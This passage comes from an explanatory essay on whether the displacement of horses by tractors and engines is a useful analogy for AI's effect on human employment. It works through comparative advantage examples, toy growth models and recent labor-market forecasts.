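Horses also became cheaper. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had tractors in 1925, but horse prices had halved in five years because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped to the South the horses they took in part exchange. This resembles Wicksell's argument about wages, in which the old input gets cheaper and so stays in use longer. Olmstead and Rhode think the fall in horse prices helps explain why the South was slow to buy tractors, and why studies comparing horses with tractors often found little difference in cost.

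Cheaper feed and horses delayed the decline but did not stop it. In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong used this against the common argument that when firms adopt a technology to cut costs, prices fall and consumers spend what they save on other things, which creates work for the people displaced. DeLong says this argument applies just as well to the oats, apples and grooming that a horse needs. Someone using it a century ago could have concluded that horses would always earn their keep, but at the margin the horse "was not worth its feed and care".

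This is a strong objection to treating falling prices as a guarantee, but it does not explain why the value of a horse's work fell faster than the cost of its upkeep. A reader asked Tim H, who wrote the LessWrong essay on horse employment, why this happened. Tim H suggested that costs other than feed were the reason, since tractors did little to make stables or vets cheaper.

The figures for farmers' time support this. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. Farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after animals in 1944, or about 63 hours for each of the 12.6 million they had left. Cheaper hay would not have reduced those hours, and their cost probably rose as more farmers had the chance of a job in town.

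Cheaper feed lowers only part of a horse's upkeep, as the invented farm from Leontief's argument shows. Suppose that 8 of the horse's yearly upkeep of 15 is feed and 7 is everything else. At first the horse saves a tenth of a tractor costing 200, or 20, which leaves the farmer 5 ahead. Then the cost of a tractor and the price of feed both halve. The horse now saves 10, but its upkeep has fallen only to 11, so the farmer loses 1 by keeping it. If the whole 15 had been feed, upkeep would have fallen to 7.5 and the farmer would have kept the horse. Once a tractor costs less than 70, the horse saves less than the 7 spent on other upkeep, so the farmer loses money by keeping it even if feed is free.

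Leontief considered cutting the horse's ration, whereas in this case the ration stays the same size but gets cheaper, and the horse is still replaced. Tim H accepted that this weakens the comparison with people, because advanced AI could lower the cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse.

### Comparative advantage

Another argument for optimism relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other goods to do it than other producers would, even if it is worse at every task. In an article on the history of anxiety about technology, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth (2015) wrote that the law of comparative advantage strongly suggests "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform", even when robots can do much more. DeLong complained that their article left out horses.

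Tim H's essay supplies the missing case with a small example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles of hauling by the horse and 10 fewer by the tractor, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

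A farmer with one of each has three acres to plough every day and can sell any hauling left over.

| | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor, with the horse hauling | 3 | 25 |
| Tractor, with the horse ploughing one acre | 3 | 30 |

The horse is most useful behind the plough, where it frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles a day. The farmer should keep the horse only if those ton-miles sell for more than its upkeep, say 80 cents a day. At 10 cents a ton-mile they bring in a dollar, so the horse is worth keeping. If competition from other tractors and lorries pushes the price down to 7 cents, they bring in only 70 cents and the horse is no longer worth keeping, even though its comparative advantage is the same.

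A better tractor can change which task suits the horse without making the horse's work more secure. If the tractor could plough 20 acres a day, each acre it ploughed would mean only 2.5 ton-miles less hauling. The horse would then have the comparative advantage in hauling, and would add 5 ton-miles a day instead of 10.

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth also call it "nonsensical" to suggest that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They are right about comparative advantage, because a producer that gives up less hauling for each acre ploughed must give up more ploughing for each ton-mile hauled. But a machine can have an absolute advantage in everything, as the tractor does here. They say workers will have useful tasks but don't promise a living wage, and they expect that some workers will need redistribution to top up their pay. The example refutes only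 the stronger claim that comparative advantage guarantees people enough to live on.

If somebody is going to feed the horse anyway, there are still gains from trade, because the farmer gets 10 extra ton-miles by letting it plough. Similarly, a person with another income could take a job that pays less than the cost of living, and both worker and employer could be better off. Some American horses ended up in roughly this position. Csorba found that, of the farms that had tractors and still worked their animals in 1956, more than 45 per cent used the animals on four days or fewer. Those horses were still useful, but four days' work is very unlikely to have covered the cost of a year's hay.

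## The horse analogy in arguments about AI and jobs

The best-known modern version of Leontief's comparison is *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015. They concede a good deal to Leontief before answering that "humans, fortunately, are not horses".

Economists often dismiss fears of mass unemployment as the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that someone in the early 1900s could have dismissed fears about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", since horses were still in demand after the telegraph and the railway arrived, and would soon have been wrong. They also reject the argument that people will always have work because human wants are unlimited, which Ricardo had relied on before he changed his mind. Demand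 for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this created almost no work for horses.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave two reasons to expect continuing demand for human work. The first was that some of what people want, such as a live play or a therapist's attention, can come only from other people. The second was that people could do many things that machines could not, from clearing a table to thinking of useful new ideas. They expected this second advantage to last for at least a decade, but they were not sure that these two kinds of work would be enough in the long run. They also argued that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, which would matter even if demand for labour collapsed.

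### Engines and AI as substitutes

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. By a perfect substitute he means something that is better by the same factor at every task. An AI that could do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute. When the factors differ, adding AI raises the physical output that an extra worker adds, because that worker frees some AI to do what it does best. Tabarrok thinks horses did not benefit in this way because engines were about 100 times better at everything horses did.

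This overstates how alike engines and horses were. The first commercial tractors could plough but could not weed between rows, and *learning more from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 sales booklet that said "Some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Tractors became a general substitute only after decades of improvement.

Being an imperfect substitute also protects workers less than Tabarrok's contrast suggests. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, working alongside the tractor doubled what the horse could add, but the horse was not worth its upkeep once the price of hauling fell. Tabarrok accepts that people's wages could similarly fall, even though they produce more, if AI makes the goods they produce cheap enough.

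He therefore also relies on technology and investment to raise human productivity, and says that horses could use neither. But a horse on a towpath was using a canal and a boat, which let it move up to about 50 times as much as it could with a cart. What matters is how fast technology that helps workers improves compared with technology that does without them. Tim H, who wrote the LessWrong essay, put this into a small model in the comments:

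*Y* = *A*ₕ*L*ᵅ*K*ₕ¹⁻ᵅ + *A*ᵣ*K*ᵣ

The first term is the output of people working with equipment, and the second is the output of robots working alone. *L* is labour, *K*ₕ is the equipment people use, *K*ᵣ is the robots, and *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive each method is. Workers receive a share α of the first term. Investors divide their capital so that it earns the same return in both uses, so when robots improve faster, they put less capital into equipment for people.

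The wage stays constant only if *A*ₕ grows at 1 − α times the rate of *A*ᵣ. If 1 − α is a third and robots improve by 10 per cent a year, the technology that helps people must improve by 3.3 per cent a year to keep wages constant. If it improves by only 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in 35 years. These rates are illustrative, but they show how wages can fall while investment is booming, whereas Tabarrok expects new capital to raise them.

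Tim H guessed that *A*ₕ was roughly fixed for horses between 1910 and 1960. Another commenter thought it might have fallen, because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. A person whose job is mainly talking to colleagues could have the same problem once most of them are AI systems.

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, argues in *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) that retraining will not help either. Retraining worked in the past because each machine could do only some tasks, which left others for people to move into. AI and humanoid robots together could do the new tasks too. RethinkX expects this change to take about fifteen years, as it says the switch from horses to cars did. Fifteen years is about right for horses in American towns, but a comparable fall in the number of horses on farms took about forty.

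The argument about retraining is sound if machines can do whatever work people turn to. In late 2026 this is much closer to true of work at a computer than of physical work. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, recorded in June 2026, Acemoglu called AI models "already quite capable in coding". But he estimated that physical tasks make up about half of American work, and said that only breakthroughs in combining AI with robotics would expose them to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, that greater capability has not led to mass layoffs even in software.

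This unevenness supports Tabarrok for now, but it may not last. Tractors were also unable to weed at first, and later ones could. Of the human advantages that Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed in 2015, the mental ones have shrunk much faster than the physical ones. Tabarrok would worry if robotics advanced greatly while AI's "raw intelligence" stagnated, because machines would then be closer to perfect substitutes for people without adding much to growth.

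### Where the money goes

In *You are not a horse* (2026), Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. That would happen only if none of the money people spend went to a person at any stage of production. A cup of coffee, for example, involves the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. Albrecht notes that Leontief's input-output method was meant to trace such chains.

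The accounting fits in one line. Let *Y* be total spending, *s*₁ the fraction of it that goes on the first product, and λ₁ the fraction of that product's price that ends up as somebody's pay, and so on for every other product. Total pay is

*W* = *Y*(*s*₁λ₁ + *s*₂λ₂ + …)

Labour's share of all spending is zero only if λ is zero for everything people buy. Albrecht supposes that AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy. The other 15 per cent of spending goes on things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 per cent of that pays for human labour. Labour then receives at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending.

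Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two percentages he chose. He has some evidence that spending on human work will persist. According to research he cites, rising incomes explain more than 75 per cent of the long-run shift towards services, so relative prices are not the main cause. In experiments, making an artwork exclusive raised the value people placed on it by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had.

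Albrecht sets out a counter-argument from the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks an ever-growing variety of AI-made goods will dilute such preferences. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, partly because there are so many other drinks. Albrecht replies that this would have to happen in every human-intensive kind of spending at once. That is true for labour demand to reach zero, but wages could fall a long way before then.

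*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labour's share of American income at 60 per cent today. If that share fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to be more than 13 times as large for total pay to stay the same. That would take about 130 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or a little under 19 years at 15 per cent. Albrecht's bound therefore allows anything from rising wages to destitution, depending on growth and on how many people share the work.

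He is right that a falling share of income need not mean falling pay. In the most extreme of the Korinek paper's three scenarios, labour's share drops to 45 per cent by 2030, but output is 32 per cent higher than without AI. Total pay is therefore only about 1 per cent lower, assuming labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher. Builders and electricians are like the horses that carried goods to railway stations, because automation elsewhere makes their work more valuable. The scenario leaves out advances in robotics, which could end that advantage, as lorries did for the horses.

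Employment can also rise while wages fall. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who appears on the Goldman podcast with Acemoglu, gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of the job, knowing the routes, so many more people could do it. There are now far more drivers, and they earn less.

Demand for horses never reached zero either, so horses themselves do not meet Albrecht's definition of "going the way of horses". The United States still had about 3 million horses in 1960, and racing and pony rides still require them.

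### Living on capital

Unlike horses, Leontief's Iowa family could own tractors, and did. Tabarrok also uses this difference in his case for wages. He argues that people will own the AI systems and spend the income on things that people make, whereas the income from mechanised farming went mostly on things horses could not provide. His claim depends on the owners' tastes. Ricardo made a similar point, which Tabarrok does not mention, when he said that labourers should prefer a landlord who keeps servants to one who buys horses.

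Income from capital gives little protection to people who own little capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. In the extreme scenario for 2030, if income without AI would have been 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital, then income with AI is 132, with 59.4 from wages and 72.6 from capital. If the poorer half own 5 per cent of the capital and earn the same return as everyone else, they get 1.6 of the extra 32.6 in capital income.

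Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest spreading ownership more widely, with Alaska as a possible model. A state fund there invests part of the oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. This was far too little to live on, but Alaskans had voted for the fund by two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee think voters elsewhere could make similar choices if their wages fell. RethinkX agrees that people, unlike horses, can decide who benefits. Leontief made the same argument when he remarked that horses don't vote. Voting gives displaced workers a way to get an income, but whether they get one depends on how people vote and what governments do.

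### Energy, land and computing power

Some writers think people will keep well-paid work because there will never be enough AI to do everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines a unit of computing power that could do either a doctor's work or an engineer's. As a doctor it produces $1,000 of value in an hour, against $200 for a human doctor. As an engineer it produces $2,000. Using it as a doctor would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient. Smith thinks this choice will remain even if AI becomes cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it.

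The argument works only if what limits AI is something people do not need. People do not need computing power, but they do need energy and land, which data centres also use. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he said the real danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy". Its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. The human doctor in his example could still have a comparative advantage but be unable to live on $200 an hour.

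Smith explains the fate of horses in the same way. Feed became cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and it became more profitable to use that land and time for other things. He thinks governments would probably stop AI from starving people, and he favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can take.

This is very close to the reasoning behind Ricardo's example, in which the farm produces more food but horses eat so much of it that less is left for people, although Smith takes his horses from the motor age, not from Ricardo. An important difference is that Ricardo's farmer has a fixed amount of land, while an economy with AI can build more power stations. People therefore lose energy only if AI's use of it grows faster than the supply.

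Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* presents the same scarcity as reassuring. It argues that computing power should stay scarce relative to human labour because transistors are approaching their minimum size and data centres will always need land and electricity. But if land and electricity keep computing power scarce, data centres are bidding against people for both.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models what happens if computing power stops being scarce. In the model, people and AI solve problems worth 1 each, and AI can solve a fraction *z* of them. If there are more problems than computing power can handle, computing power has a price, and people earn money by saving some of it. If there is more than enough computing power for every problem, its price falls to zero. AI that can work without a person then takes on every problem, and everyone who knows less than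 the AI becomes unemployed.

Entrepreneurs can prevent this by finding new problems for AI to work on. Suppose it costs *C* to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt and somebody can check. As long as *C* is less than *z*, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again, and its price settles at *z* − *C*. With *z* at 0.8 and *C* at 0.3, the price is 0.5. Garicano concludes that people become "horses" only if AI can work alone, there is more computing power than the available problems can use, and new problems cost too much to define.

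This shows why cheap AI need not make people redundant, but their wages could be very low. If *C* rises to 0.75, the price of computing power falls to 0.05, and human time that is valuable only because it saves computing power becomes worth little too. The model also leaves out food, land and energy, so it cannot represent Smith's worry or Ricardo's farm. The Korinek model likewise has only labour and one kind of capital.

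Acemoglu and Johnson draw on Ricardo's argument about machinery and the experience of the textile workers. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough extra hiring in other sectors. Workers must also be able to push for a share of the gains. Their comparison with AI is about jobs and bargaining power rather than what the workers' replacement consumes, which is the point of comparison with Ricardo's horses.

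### Forecasts from past transitions

Goldman Sachs forecast in January 2026 that AI would displace 6–7 per cent of American jobs. As Edwards reported, its economists assumed that AI would eventually raise labour productivity by 15 per cent and calculated the job losses from how many workers past productivity gains had displaced, not from their estimate that AI could automate 25 per cent of work hours. Their forecast that unemployment would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points also assumes that firms take about ten years to adopt AI. Goldman Sachs's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) adds that the effects would be "much larger" if most of the change came early.

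Goldman has since raised its estimate of displacement. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that in October 2026 Joseph Briggs put it at up to 9 per cent of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 per cent. He still assumed a 15 per cent gain in productivity. 赵颖 (Zhao Ying) gives the historical rates behind these numbers in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Multiplying those rates by 15 gives Goldman's totals.

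| | For each 1% gain in productivity | For a 15% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose or leave their jobs | 0.5–0.6% | 7.5–9% |
| Reduction in hiring | 0.2% | 3% |
| Peak rise in unemployment | 0.3–0.4 points | 4.5–6 points, if it came all at once |

The last entry is a simple extrapolation, not a Goldman forecast. The rise in unemployment from each gain fades after about two years, so the total rise stays small if the gains are spread out. Briggs expects it to be less than one percentage point in any year. He also found that companies have mostly automated during recessions, so the job losses may not be spread evenly.

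All these rates come from periods in which machines took over some tasks and people found others. An estimate of how new transport technology affected horses, based on the canals and railways, would have shown temporary losses on some routes and growing employment overall. Although accurate for the past, it would have been useless for predicting the effect of the tractor. In a passage quoted in *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, Goldman's economists acknowledge that their forecast is conditional. They doubt that higher unemployment will be permanent as long as human labour "maintains a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production". RethinkX and Tabarrok disagree about whether it will.

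Even a repeat of the recent past would not be entirely reassuring. Acemoglu says that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction, and that in the United States job creation has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, especially for workers without a degree. He expects AI to cause net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent over five years, and larger ones later if companies keep investing in replacing workers.

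So far the losses are small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, not counting jobs they left unfilled. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. About 25 per cent of American workplaces now use AI. Over roughly the same period as the layoffs, construction linked to data centres added 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

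Korinek and colleagues think such figures could mean either that AI's effect on jobs will stay small or that a much larger change is beginning. Their scenarios hardly differ before 2027, but in the extreme one nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. Similarly, the number of horses in America kept rising for more than a decade after the first commercial tractors went on sale in 1902.
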